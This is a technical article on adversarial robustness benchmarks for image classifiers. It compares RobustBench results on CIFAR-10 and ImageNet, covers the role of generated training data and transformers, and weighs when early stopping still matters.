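In April 2026, the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed it first in June. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July, its newest CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 were from 2024. A more robust transformer from 2025 was missing from the April list, so the leaderboard no longer shows the best published result.

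These are the main steps on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Network | Extra images | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real, unlabelled | 59.53% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 60.07% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 64.20% |
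| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 74.97% |

One leaderboard entry has a higher AutoAttack score than any of these. It adds a filter called MeanSparse to the WideResNet-94-16 after training, which raises the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the filter reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. On another network, the filter raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness when a defence adds unusual components.

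Transformers did not lead on CIFAR-10 until they were trained with generated data. The best transformer on the leaderboard, XCiT-L12, scores 57.58%. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, with different shares of generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with original images only and 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of the training mix.

On ImageNet, transformers were already among the most robust networks. By June 2024, the highest accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard was about 59.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. One-step training of a ResNet-50 had achieved roughly half that under PGD in 2020. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits part of the progress to larger networks, such as the transformer Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L.

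Pretraining also matters on ImageNet, where one successful recipe starts from strong pretrained networks and trains them with a two-step version of AutoAttack's PGD. Pretraining has helped less on CIFAR-10, where a pretrained WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 scores 54.92% on RobustBench, 4.6 points below the same architecture trained with unlabelled images.

### Where early stopping still matters

The three most robust CIFAR-10 recipes in the table all still train on ten-step PGD with the TRADES loss, although the best one-step methods match PGD when no extra data is used.

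They choose checkpoints in different ways. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images, test the weights on them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keep the best. For a WideResNet-28-10, this adds roughly 6% to the computation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), the code for Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, extends Wang and colleagues' code, so it may choose checkpoints in the same way. Wu, Song and colleagues instead train on all 50,000 original images and use the last checkpoint. Their 74.97% shows that a leading result no longer requires early stopping.

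Selecting the best checkpoint instead of using the final one made almost no difference in Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million generated images. The two differed by at most 0.3 points under AutoAttack, and in some runs the final one was slightly better. Selection is still an easy safeguard against unexpected failures, but ending a run when accuracy levels off could miss further gains, since training six times as long added 3.6 points.

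Early stopping still makes a large difference when extra data is scarce. Without generated images, the final checkpoint in the same study was about nine points less robust than the best one, even though training used TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing. With 100,000 generated images, the gap was still more than five points. The stronger remedies for robust overfitting can reduce this gap to about a point on CIFAR-10, but they need testing on each new dataset.

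The amount of data needed to make early stopping unnecessary also depends on the data's quality. In one of Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted formulas, overfitting starts sooner when the generated images are poor. The threshold of 500,000 images comes from one network, a good generator and 400-epoch runs, so it may not hold in a field such as medical imaging, where there may be few images for training a generator.
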